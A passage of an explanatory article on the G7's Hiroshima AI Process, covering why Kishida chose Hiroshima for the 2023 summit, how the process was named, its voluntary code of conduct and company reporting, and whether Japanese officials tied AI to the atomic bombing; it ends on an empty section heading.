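# Hiroshima as the Setting and Name of the G7's 2023 AI Process

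## The 2023 Hiroshima summit and the naming of the AI process

The Hiroshima AI Process is a G7 initiative on rules for advanced artificial intelligence. The G7, or Group of Seven, consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. G7 leaders launched the Process in May 2023 at their annual summit in Hiroshima, in western Japan. By the end of the year, their governments had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

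At 8:15 a.m. on 6 August 1945, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, the first use of such a weapon in war. The bomb destroyed the city and killed about 140,000 people. A second one killed some 70,000 in Nagasaki three days later. The Japanese word for a place with this past is *hibakuchi* (被爆地, "atomic-bombed place"), which English versions of official texts usually translate as "A-bombed city". A *hibakusha* is a survivor of the bombings. Readers could easily take a name that joins Hiroshima to a powerful new technology as a warning. The speeches and documents of 2023 give a fair idea of whether Japanese officials meant it as one.

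### How AI reached the agenda

The G7 presidency rotates annually, and Japan held it in 2023. Keiichi Ono was the "sherpa" of the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, meaning the official who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf. Ono (2023) wrote in *広島サミットを貫いた二本の「縦糸」* ("The two warp threads that ran through the Hiroshima summit") that the chair sets the year's priorities and leads the work on them. The other members argue over the chair's ideas but respect them as far as they can.

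Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, became one of those priorities late and quickly. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 10 April 2023 Kishida met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a month later he announced a government strategy council on AI. Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023) lists privacy, copyright and false information as concerns at the time. In the week of the summit Altman told a US Senate panel that governments would need to regulate increasingly powerful models, and members of the European Parliament had just taken a first step towards rules covering ChatGPT, as RTÉ reported from Hiroshima. The Japan Times (2023) also listed job losses as a risk. These concerns were common in spring 2023, and the leaders would have faced them in any host city.

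### Why Kishida chose the city

Kishida announced the venue on 23 May 2022, during a visit to Tokyo by the US president, Joe Biden. ChatGPT was released six months later, so generative AI of that kind is very unlikely to have influenced the decision. According to Jiji Press' *G7サミット、広島で開催へ 岸田首相決定、バイデン氏支持* (2022), Kishida cited the war in Ukraine and wanted the G7 to show that it firmly rejected both nuclear threats and attempts to overturn the international order. The agency also pointed to local hopes and to his own career. He represented a Hiroshima constituency in parliament and had long campaigned for a world without nuclear weapons. His spokesman traced that commitment to his grandmother, who came from the city and told him about the bombing when he was a child.

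Daryl Kimball (2023) of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, also writes in *G-7 Leaders Confront Human Cost of Nuclear War* that Kishida picked Hiroshima to raise nuclear disarmament on the world's agenda. According to the article, Kishida told reporters on 15 May that all disarmament work has to start by conveying what the bombing was like.

On 19 May, the first day of the summit, Kishida received the other leaders in the Peace Memorial Park and took them through its museum, explaining exhibits himself. They spoke with Keiko Ogura, an 85-year-old hibakusha, then laid a wreath at the cenotaph for the victims, which holds 333,907 names. They also planted a cherry tree that had survived the bombing, according to *Visit to Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum, Wreath-Laying Ceremony at the Cenotaph* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023). The public saw none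 of the museum visit, which lasted about 40 minutes, because the government barred the press and hung white fabric over the glass walls. In *Following conclusion of Hiroshima Summit*, an article for the city's daily paper, the Chugoku Shimbun, Tanaka (2023) writes that this was "perhaps out of consideration for the United States".

The leaders settled the AI question only hours after the museum visit, over a working lunch that began at about 1:45 p.m. and lasted about 80 minutes. They discussed nuclear disarmament at dinner. Ono wrote that the leaders' remarks that evening convinced him it was valuable to hold the nuclear discussion on the same day as the visit to the park. He drew no such lesson about the AI decision, although it came sooner after the museum visit.

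### The mandate

The leaders put their instruction into paragraph 38 of the summit communiqué, in the section on digital policy, which stands in full in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) ("G7 Hiroshima Summit"). They asked "relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process, through a G7 working group". The group was to be inclusive and to cooperate with two bodies: the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that does much of the G7's analytical work, and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for practical projects. Its purpose was "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The leaders suggested five topics:

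- governance
- intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- foreign information manipulation, including disinformation
- responsible use of the technology

Two government texts differ on what the ministers had to do within the year. Under the provisional Japanese translation, they had to set up the Process. Under the official summary of the lunch, they had to discuss the subject promptly and report results. Ono gave this second, more demanding reading that summer.

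The rest of the paragraph covers the "shared democratic values" that should guide digital policy, including fairness, privacy and safety, as well as protection from online abuse and children's safety on internet platforms. The leaders did not mention the bombing or nuclear weapons in it, or describe AI as a danger on that scale. They treated AI as one of several new technologies, alongside virtual worlds and quantum computing.

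### Where the name came from

On 30 April, three weeks before the summit, the G7's digital ministers agreed to hold talks on generative AI, on the same five topics that the leaders' communiqué later listed. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023) ("On the Hiroshima AI Process") shows the ministers' declaration and the communiqué side by side on one slide, and the two overlap almost completely. The leaders added their own authority, a deadline and the word "Hiroshima".

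The earliest known public use of the name is Kishida's. He told Japanese media in an interview on 15 May that the leaders would launch a "Hiroshima AI Process" to work towards international rules, according to The Asia Business Daily's *G7 "Need for AI Regulation... Discussing Hiroshima Process, Reporting Results This Year"*. The name therefore came from Japan and was in place before the leaders met, though it is unclear whether Kishida or an official thought of it. Kishida also spoke to reporters that day about conveying the reality of the bombing, but neither report connects the two subjects. Neither the communiqué nor the government's summary of the lunch gives a reason for the name, and foreign reporters repeated it without one. Gulf News reported only that the leaders "are calling" the talks by that name.

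The plainest explanation for the AI process's name is that G7 texts and meetings are named after the host location. A Hiroshima Prefecture record lists the seven summits Japan has hosted since 1979, each named after its venue, from Tokyo to Ise-Shima. The Embassy of Japan in the UK's list, *G7広島サミット及び関連会合* (2023) ("The G7 Hiroshima summit and related meetings"), shows the same pattern for the 2023 ministers' meetings, including the labour ministers' Kurashiki meeting and the health ministers' Nagasaki meeting. Nagasaki also suffered an atomic bombing, but the venue is enough to explain that meeting's name.

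The summit's documents fit this explanation quite well. The leaders and their guests issued a "Hiroshima Action Statement" on food security, and the G7 published a "Hiroshima Vision" on fair access to vaccines and other medicines in a health emergency. Neither has any evident tie to 1945, though the city's name also appears in the title of the "Hiroshima Vision on Nuclear Disarmament", where that tie is central.

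Custom does not fully explain the name, though. Of the six leaders' statements that Ono counts, the communiqué and the texts on food and nuclear disarmament have "Hiroshima" in their titles, but the statements on Ukraine and economic security and the clean-energy plan do not. Japan could also have left the city out of the AI initiative's name, so someone chose to include it. A likely motive was to keep Japan's role in view after the summit, since the Process was meant to continue, and perhaps Kishida's role as well, since Hiroshima was his political base. This is an inference, and no official gave it as the reason.

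The Japanese spelling is a further, though weak, clue to whether the name alludes to the bombing. Writers often put the city's name in the phonetic script katakana (ヒロシマ) when they mean the bombed city and its message, and in ordinary characters (広島) when they mean the place. Kishida's 2022 disarmament programme, the "Hiroshima Action Plan", is written with the katakana form, while the AI Process is written with the ordinary characters. But the summit's Vision on nuclear disarmament is also written with the ordinary characters, even though it is about the bomb.

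### Kishida's closing statement

Kishida ended the summit on 21 May with a press conference in the Peace Memorial Park. This was the occasion to link AI with the bombing, if he had wanted to. *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio* (2023), the government's translation of his opening statement, begins with a city "instantly reduced to ashes". Kishida then spoke of the architect Kenzo Tange, who placed the cenotaph and the museum on a straight line from the ruined Atomic Bomb Dome. He said that this axis represents the philosophy that has guided Japan since the war.

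Kishida described Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Japan's mission, as chair, to uphold an international order based on the rule of law and to show its determination to defend peace and prosperity. He called Hiroshima "a symbol of the pledge for peace" and said, "No other place would have been as suited as Hiroshima". In context, he meant that Hiroshima was suited to conveying that determination, not to everything the summit did.

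Kishida referred to Hiroshima several times. He said the G7 leaders had two responsibilities, to protect their people in a dangerous world and to keep pursuing the ideal of a world without nuclear weapons. He also said those weapons will disappear when all eight billion people become "citizens of Hiroshima", and the Chugoku Shimbun (2023) led its extra edition that day with the line. Kishida extended the meaning of Hiroshima beyond nuclear weapons to territorial integrity and the rule of law, but not to technology.

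He did not mention AI or any other digital subject, although the statement found room for food, climate, gender, supply chains, China, North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens, and a pledge of 200 million dollars to a global health fund. The published translation stops before the reporters' questions, so it doesn't show whether he mentioned AI in his answers, but a deliberate message would have been in the prepared text. An article on the summit that the Government of Japan published for foreign readers also leaves out the AI Process. It introduces Hiroshima as the first city to suffer an atomic attack and describes the nuclear and food statements.

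### What his aides wrote

Two men close to Kishida wrote about both Hiroshima and the AI Process that summer, and both kept the two subjects separate. Seiji Kihara, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, had sat in on the meeting with Altman. His newsletter to constituents of 5 June, *Ｇ７広島サミットを終えて* ("After the G7 Hiroshima Summit"; Kihara, 2023), summed up the results under four keywords: peace, cooperation, Asia and Hiroshima. Under "Hiroshima" he explained that the main aim of meeting in a hibakuchi was to confront the leaders with the reality of the bombing and have them convey it to the whole world. The rest of that section is about nuclear weapons. He mentioned the AI Process in a separate passage on the economy and economic security.

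Kihara also devoted a separate column to developing AI in a humane and democratic way. He wrote that AI is said to be a once-in-a-century innovation, like the steam engine in the eighteenth century, electricity and the combustion engine in the nineteenth, and information technology in the twentieth. It could help teachers fit lessons to each child and doctors make faster diagnoses, he wrote, but criminals could misuse it, it could infringe copyright, and some people fear its use for military purposes. Although the newsletter was about a summit in Hiroshima, he did not connect this last fear to the atomic bomb.

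Kihara's conclusion also weighs against the comparison with nuclear weapons. He wrote that nobody can stop the innovations humanity produces, and that what matters is using them properly and making them serve daily life. Japanese leaders do not talk about nuclear weapons this way, since their declared goal is to get rid of them. Kihara's reason for an international process was simply that AI crosses borders.

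Ono's article has the same layout. He devoted a whole section to what it meant to discuss nuclear disarmament in "the hibakuchi Hiroshima". He argued that the place had given added weight to the visit of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and must have helped the summit earn an "A" from a research group at the University of Toronto, the first such grade since 1978. The AI Process gets one sentence in another section, between climate and health. Ono clearly believed in the setting's influence and credited it with a lot, so his leaving AI out of the Hiroshima section is more significant than it would be from an official indifferent to the city's past.

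### Criticism of the summit's nuclear results

The argument over Hiroshima's symbolism in 2023 was about nuclear weapons. In the Vision on Nuclear Disarmament, the first G7 leaders' document on the subject, the leaders restated the goal of a world without them and stressed that no one had used them in war for 77 years. They also wrote that their own arsenals "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war and coercion". They did not mention the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 2017 agreement that bans them.

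Kimball judged that the text fell short of the occasion. In November 2022 the G20 had called any use or threat of nuclear weapons inadmissible. The G7 leaders in Hiroshima condemned only use or threats by Russia, in the context of Ukraine, although Kishida had told the French president in January that he wanted an absolute rejection. His closing statement was broader than the document he had negotiated, saying, "We must not use nuclear weapons, we must not threaten with nuclear weapons." The narrower wording is understandable, since three G7 members have nuclear weapons and the other four, including Japan, rely on American protection.

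Survivors were angrier. Jiro Hamasumi, an official of the national federation of survivors' groups, said he was "outraged" that the leaders had endorsed deterrence and had not mentioned the hibakusha. Hiromu Morishita, who was 92 and had spent years telling his story in Japan and abroad, told Tanaka that he had had high hopes but saw no progress. The Japan Times called the meeting "rich in symbolism" but "meager on substance".

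The government answered that the visit and the document were themselves steps forward. Kihara thought it historic that leaders of nuclear powers had toured the museum and laid flowers together. Kishida argued that the ban treaty could not work without the nuclear states, none of which has joined it, and that Japan should act as a bridge to them. He seems to have had his critics in mind when he told the press conference that "pursuing an ideal is different from dreaming" and that realistic steps were the way to reach the ideal.

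*Two years on, has Hiroshima Summit lost its significance?* (2025), an editorial in the local paper, The Chugoku Shimbun, said that the outcome had fallen far short of what the city's people hoped for and asked whether the Vision was already a dead letter. It reviewed what remained of the summit, down to the leaders who had since lost office, but did not mention the AI process that bears the city's name, either as a legacy or as a misuse of that name.

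## The guiding principles, the code of conduct and the company reports

The G7 met the deadline its leaders had set in Hiroshima, issuing the guiding principles, the code of conduct and a wider policy framework between 30 October and 6 December 2023. If the city's history shaped the substance of the Process as well as its name, some sign of it should appear in these texts.

### The texts of 2023

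G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code in a statement of 30 October 2023, two days before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit. The shorter text, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, sets out eleven principles, each with a few lines of explanation. The G7 addressed it to organisations that develop or use "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models (large models on which others build products). These organisations may be companies, universities, civil society groups or public bodies.

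The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has almost the same eleven headings as the guiding principles, but more detail under each. In the principles, for example, the G7 calls only for public reports with "meaningful information" about major new releases. In the code, it also lists what those reports should contain, including the results of safety tests and the system's significant limitations.

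Neither the guiding principles nor the code of conduct has legal force. The G7 describes the code as "voluntary guidance", and each government may apply it in its own way. The G7 asks companies to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so it saw the code partly as a stopgap. The texts use "must" only for states' existing duties under human rights law. They use "should not" even for the firmest demand on companies, which is not to build systems that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety.

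On 1 December 2023, the G7 digital ministers combined this work into the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. According to their statement that day, the framework has four parts: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects such as a contest for ideas to counter disinformation.

The ministers also extended the principles to "all AI actors", meaning everyone who designs, supplies or uses advanced AI, as far as each principle fits their role. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* adds a twelfth principle, on responsible use. Under it, people and organisations should improve their own and others' understanding of AI, including how it can worsen disinformation, and share what they learn about new risks. In a work plan for 2024, the ministers promised to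 seek support from more governments and companies and to propose ways to monitor the code.

The leaders endorsed the whole package on 6 December in the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023) and called on AI actors to support the principles and the code.

### The eleven actions

Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa sorted the code's actions into three groups in *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. The table uses their groups and keeps the code's numbering.

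| Purpose | Action | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release |
| | 2 | Find and fix weaknesses and patterns of misuse after release |
| | 5 | Adopt and publish policies on governance, risk management and privacy |
| | 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders |
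| | 7 | Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where technically feasible |
| | 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property |
| Informing others | 3 | Report publicly on what systems can do, their limits and their suitable uses |
| | 4 | Share information and report incidents to industry, governments, civil society and academia |
| Serving society | 8 | Give priority to research on reducing risks |
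| | 9 | Give priority to AI for the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education |
| | 10 | Help to develop and adopt international technical standards |

Some of the actions are much easier to check than others. An outsider with access could find out whether a company limits who can copy its unreleased models, as the G7 advises under Action 6. Action 9 is harder to check because it is closer to a hope about what companies will choose to build.

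### One action in practice

In Action 1, the longest in the code, the G7 asks developers to test systems at several points, "in particular before deployment", using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method it names is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers should also work in secure environments, keep records of their data and decisions, reduce the risks they find, and document all this.

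The OECD turned the code into questions for companies in its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. The first section deals mainly with this action and has eight questions, including how the organisation classifies risks, whether it uses independent experts, and how it tests whether a system is fit to move "beyond the development stage". Most answers are free text, with no minimum standard.

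Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the fuller responses. The company looks for three dangerous capabilities in its most capable models: helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction, helping someone carry out highly destructive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. It may release a model with low or medium risk under appropriate safeguards, but a model with high or critical risk first needs further review and stronger protection. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

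Microsoft describes three kinds of testing. In the first, people try to make the system misbehave. The developers usually do this, but a separate team of specialists, set up in 2018, tests the highest-risk systems. Microsoft then uses software to try many variations on the attacks people have devised. Finally, it measures how often harmful output occurs. One AI model plays a hostile user, the system under test responds, and another model grades the exchange using instructions from human experts. Staff compare these grades with human ones and adjust the instructions.

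Microsoft acknowledges that many common benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. But its answer on testing describes only its methods. It gives no results and no example of a release that testing delayed or stopped, so readers cannot tell from it how well those methods work.

Other companies answered the same question differently. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, examined its GPT-4o model before launch. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with a single sentence directing readers to a section of the company's website. Anthropic may well test as thoroughly as the other two companies, but its report alone does not show this.

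These differences matter because comparison was one of the framework's aims. In January 2026 Brookings, a research institute in Washington, published a study of the first round of reports. Brookings judged that the framework could become an important advance in international AI governance. It also judged that companies had found the exercise useful, but that the reports were hard to compare.

The OECD publishes the organisations' answers on a page where it states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what they submit. Under its rules, it can remove an organisation from a separate page that recognises participants if the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. That is a mild penalty, and someone would first have to discover the problem.

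### Traces of the bombing

The principles, the code and the ministers' statement do not mention the atomic bombing, peace or the military use of AI. The word "Hiroshima" appears in them only in the names of the Process, its texts and its working group.

The code mentions nuclear risk once. Action 1 lists seven kinds of risk that developers should consider, beginning with "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" (CBRN). The concern is that AI could make it easier to develop, acquire or use such weapons, including for groups other than states. The passage does not compare AI itself to the bomb. The list does not appear in the guiding principles, where a symbolic reference would have been more natural than in a technical checklist.

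The code's wording came largely from Washington. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by Inflection AI, an American company that supported the code, describes it as building on commitments made at the White House in July 2023. In those commitments, leading US developers promised to examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the control of physical systems, self-replication and societal harms such as bias. The G7 listed these risks in the same order and used many of the same phrases, including the one about lowering "barriers to entry".

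The G7 most likely added "nuclear" to complete the usual list of "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" (CBRN), though the word is suggestive in a document named after Hiroshima. CBRN is a standard term in defence and emergency planning, and the US president's executive order on AI, signed on the day the code was released, also includes all four words.

The last risk on the list is that one event could set off "a chain reaction" with harmful effects on "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This sounds more like an allusion to the bombing, and a drafter may have intended one, but there is no evidence of it and the ordinary meaning is enough to explain the text. An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction, and one destroyed the city of Hiroshima. But people commonly use the phrase for failures that spread, for example from a power grid to hospitals,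 and "domain activity" makes little sense as a reference to 1945. The EU later put nearly the same sentence into the preamble of its AI Act as a general description of large-scale risk.

The OECD's original questionnaire has no question about nuclear weapons or any other weapons. Microsoft raised the subject unprompted because its own safety policy covers it.

Only the leaders' statement of 6 December mentions both the bombing and the AI process. The leaders began by recalling their commitments in Hiroshima, "a city that suffered an atomic bombing" and that has become a symbol of peace. They then discussed Ukraine, Gaza, China, development, climate and trade, and reached AI eight pages later. There they praised the framework as a sign that "we can act quickly" on new technologies, but did not mention the city's past. In a passage on economic security, they promised to keep their cutting-edge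 technologies from strengthening militaries that threaten peace. They did not mention AI in that passage, although it would have been an obvious place to do so.

### Companies and countries that have joined

Building the reporting system took much longer than writing the code. Between July and September 2024, under Italy's G7 presidency, the OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington advocacy group. The final version opened on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the code was published.

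CAIDP counts 17 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, in the first wave of reports that April. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives 19, and the dates on the OECD's list support the higher figure. The total reached 25 by the end of the year and was still 25 on 4 May 2026.

France promoted the reporting system during its 2026 G7 presidency. On 28 May, alongside a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris, the OECD (2026) launched a second version. It is simpler for small companies, has separate questions for companies that develop models and those that only use them, and takes account of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it.

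By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports from this second round, bringing the total to 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Ten of the 35 came from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP. The first round had none from France, so France's G7 presidency probably made a difference. But fewer than half of the organisations that pledged in May had reported by then, and the French model developer Mistral AI was among those that had not. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not listed for either round. The new reports also came increasingly from companies that use AI rather than build it, which broadens participation but gives the public little more information about the most powerful models.

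Governments take part through the Friends Group, which Kishida launched in a speech in Paris in May 2024. It grew from 49 countries and regions to 66 by March 2026, and held both of its in-person meetings in a Tokyo hotel, not in Hiroshima. In its action plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes itself as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the Process, so joining shows goodwill but does not commit a member to regulate. A parallel "Partners' Community" of companies and other organisations grew from 16 founding members in February 2025 to 38.

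*「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* ("Outline of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026"), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes a modest one-year plan for members and partners. The OECD, the Japanese ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry plan to run a workshop on the reporting framework. Other members will hold seminars and share information online. The Japanese ministry, a Singaporean regulator and Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school that has filed two reports, will study how the framework fits with national rules.

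### Judgements of the Process as policy

Habuka and Socol de la Osa make the most developed case for the code. They argue that it can work as "common guidance" without legal force. Companies may adopt it as good practice or because they expect later laws, businesses may cite it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. Governments could also draw on it when writing their own rules. If several did, those rules would be more compatible, and a company would not have to prove the same thing in different ways in each country.

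They also found that the code already overlapped heavily with policies in the G7 countries. This helps their argument, because governments can more easily build on familiar policies, but it also means the code added fairly little. David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, took that view in GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*, an article on the launch of the Friends Group. He called the Process a rather incremental attempt at global regulation, and thought it showed that Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate AI.

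CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, supports the Process but objects to its lack of legal force. In June 2025 it welcomed the Process as "critical progress" and the first company reports as a meaningful step, but told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked them to turn the principles into enforceable law, to ban uses of AI that violate human rights, and to require the shutdown of systems that escape human control. This criticism is consistent with the G7's own description of the code as something for companies to follow while governments work on lasting rules.

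The ministers answered in December 2023 that the result "shows that democracies can act quickly". A comparison with the EU's binding AI Act supports them. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the European Parliament approved it only in March 2024, while the G7 went from the summit to a complete framework in just over six months. The World Economic Forum (2025), another member of the Partners' Community, adds that a voluntary scheme lets countries without AI institutions adopt shared principles before they legislate.

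The G7's speed is a good defence of the code as a first step, but a weaker one three years later, when reporting is still voluntary and nobody verifies the reports. The G7 could also move fast because it asked for little that was new and gave nobody the power to enforce the code.

The G7's own interest in the Process has also been uneven. In 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders' main statement on AI focused on prosperity and launched a "roadmap" for getting businesses to adopt the technology. The Process had a secondary role, as a way to build trust. That December, the G7's ministers noted "interest in its continued uptake" when discussing the reporting framework, which they credited to Italy's presidency. France's relaunch of the framework the following spring brought in more companies but left participation voluntary.

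## What Japanese officials said about Hiroshima and AI after the summit

Japanese officials spent the three years after the May 2023 summit promoting the Process abroad. In their main speeches on it, three prime ministers talked about trust, disinformation and economic growth but did not mention the bombing. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons came up in an expert group on disarmament and in a speech by a former minister.

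### Kishida's speeches, 2023–2024

On 9 October 2023 Kishida presented the Process to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on how the internet should be run, which Japan was hosting in Kyoto. The text of his message is in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023). He said that people had called generative AI an innovation "comparable to the Internet", and that it was "about to change human history". The dangers he named were fake images and disinformation that disrupt society. Like Kihara that summer, he used a comparison with a peaceful invention to convey how much AI mattered.

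Kishida also told the forum that he had proposed the Process to promote international discussion on reliable AI. He did not say why it was named after Hiroshima. He did mention another city's past when he opened the forum that same day, praising Kyoto's "rich history and tradition", according to the Prime Minister's Office.

Kishida joined Britain's AI Safety Summit by video on 2 November. The summit was about the risks of the newest AI, so it would have been a natural place to compare AI with the bomb. The Japan Times reported that he referred to the G7's statement of 30 October on the Process, and a note published by the Cabinet Office of Japan describes his remarks as part of the effort to win support beyond the G7. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) records only that he attended, so it is unclear whether he mentioned the bombing.

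In February 2024 the Government of Japan published an article about the Process in *Kizuna*, its magazine for foreign readers. The article covers the summit, the principles, the code and Japan's plans for an AI safety institute, but does not mention the bombing. Its photograph of the summit shows the leaders on a dock in front of the famous floating gate of Itsukushima Shrine, on an island near the city. The leaders also laid a wreath at the cenotaph during the summit, and a photograph of that would have given the article a very different tone.

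Kishida gave his main speech on the Process on 2 May 2024 in Paris, at a side event of the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. The event lasted about 20 minutes and began with a video about the Process, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2024). The OECD's secretary-general and representatives of Mexico and Singapore also spoke, and Altman, who joined online, thanked Kishida for his leadership.

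In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, Kishida (2024) said AI would help with problems such as healthcare and climate change but also had a "dark side", giving disinformation as an example. He announced the Friends Group and promised support for technology that verifies who created a piece of content. He ended by urging his audience to "prosper under the light of AI". He did not mention the bombing, nuclear weapons or peace.

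He described the Friends Group as countries "supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". The phrase could easily suggest the spirit of Hiroshima itself, which in Japan usually means the city's call for peace. Kishida did not define it, but the rest of the speech gives it a fairly plain content:

- AI affects all of humanity, so many countries should share an understanding of how to develop and use it.
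- Governments should reduce its risks while making the most of its opportunities.
- They should put the guiding principles and the code of conduct into practice together.
- People everywhere should be able to benefit from "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI".

Later speakers replaced "spirit" with more ordinary words. Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, spoke of countries that support "these ideas and efforts", and the next prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke of friends who have endorsed "the principles". These phrases would have been unlikely substitutes if "spirit" had referred to Hiroshima's experience in 1945.

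In the Japanese original of his Paris speech, Kishida described the principles and the code as duties that AI developers should observe (守るべき責務). The English version has only principles and a code "for AI developers", which better fits their voluntary status.

Kishida gave a keynote to the full OECD meeting on the same day. In the excerpts that the government published as *Co-Creation of the Flow of Change* (Kishida, 2024), he spoke of Russia's aggression against Ukraine and "new horrors in the Middle East". He later cited the Process as an example of the OECD's digital work, but did not connect AI to war.

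### Ishiba, Takaichi and their ministers, 2025–2026

Ishiba sent a video message to the first in-person meeting of the Friends Group, which opened in Tokyo on 27 February 2025. In *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA for the Hiroshima AI Process Friends*, Ishiba (2025) listed information manipulation and leaks of sensitive data as risks, then announced a law on AI that would help make Japan "the friendliest country in the world" for developing and using it. Neither his message nor the foreign ministry's summary of the closing remarks by Akiko Ikuina, a parliamentary vice-minister, mentions the bombing.

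Two months later, Ishiba did speak about Japan as a bombed country, in an interview with Hiroshima's daily paper. "The role of the A-bombed nation is to find common ground", he said in Nakagawa's *Chugoku Shimbun interviews Prime Minister Ishiba* (2025). He was using the phrase in its usual context of nuclear weapons, and meant common ground within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop their spread, whose members include countries with and without them.

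The government returned to Hiroshima once for a forum on AI safety. The Cabinet Office and the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that studies how to evaluate AI, held it on 15 and 16 January 2026 for companies, experts and international organisations. *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026), by NICT, a national research institute for communications technology, describes the subject as AI safety, security and trustworthiness. The tentative programme in Japan AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ* began with talks on Japan's AI policy and strategy, followed by a panel on the Process. The organisers evidently saw some value in using Hiroshima as both the name and the venue, though that could be simple branding.

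Takaichi's message to the Friends Group's second in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 15 March 2026, contains the most detailed history of the Process by a prime minister. It begins in 2016, seven years before the Hiroshima summit. Takaichi was then minister for internal affairs and communications, and she proposed international talks on AI at a G7 ministers' meeting hosted by Japan. Those talks led to guidelines for AI research and development. Takaichi (2026), in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, presented the 2023 initiative as a continuation of that work. She may have had a political interest in linking the Process to her own earlier role, but her account fits the record, since the G7's digital ministers had chosen the topics of the Process before the leaders met in Hiroshima.

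At the closing ceremony the next day, Tomoaki Shimada, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, called AI a pillar of Japan's growth strategy. He also promised to work with other countries, including poorer ones, on AI suited to their circumstances, according to the official overview in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026). The overview does not mention the bombing.

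Another vice-minister, Onishi, addressed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. By then officials were using stronger language about danger. Onishi said high-performance AI was making the risks more complex and more serious, but the risks he meant were false information, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and cyberattacks. He cited the Process as proof that Japan had led the international debate, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon.

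| Date | Speaker or publication | Audience | Process mentioned? | Bombing mentioned? | AI risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Oct 2023 | Kishida | Internet Governance Forum, Kyoto | Yes | No | Fake images, disinformation |
| 2 Nov 2023 | Kishida | AI Safety Summit, by video | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Feb 2024 | *Kizuna* | Foreign readers | Yes | No | Disinformation |
| 2 May 2024 | Kishida | OECD side event, Paris | Yes | No | Disinformation |
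| 27 Feb 2025 | Ishiba | Friends Group, Tokyo | Yes | No | Information manipulation, data leaks |
| 15 Mar 2026 | Takaichi | Friends Group, Tokyo | Yes | No | Information security |
| 16 Mar 2026 | Shimada (official overview) | Friends Group, Tokyo | In the meeting's name | No | None |
| July 2026 | Onishi | UN Global Dialogue | Yes | No | False information, privacy, intellectual property, cyberattacks |

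No sentence in these texts links the Process to the bombing. Kihara's June 2023 newsletter contains both the word *hibakuchi* and the name of the Process, but in separate passages. No parliamentary answer or remark at a minister's press conference linking the two has come to light, though the parliamentary record is very large and one may exist.

### Governor Yuzaki's declaration

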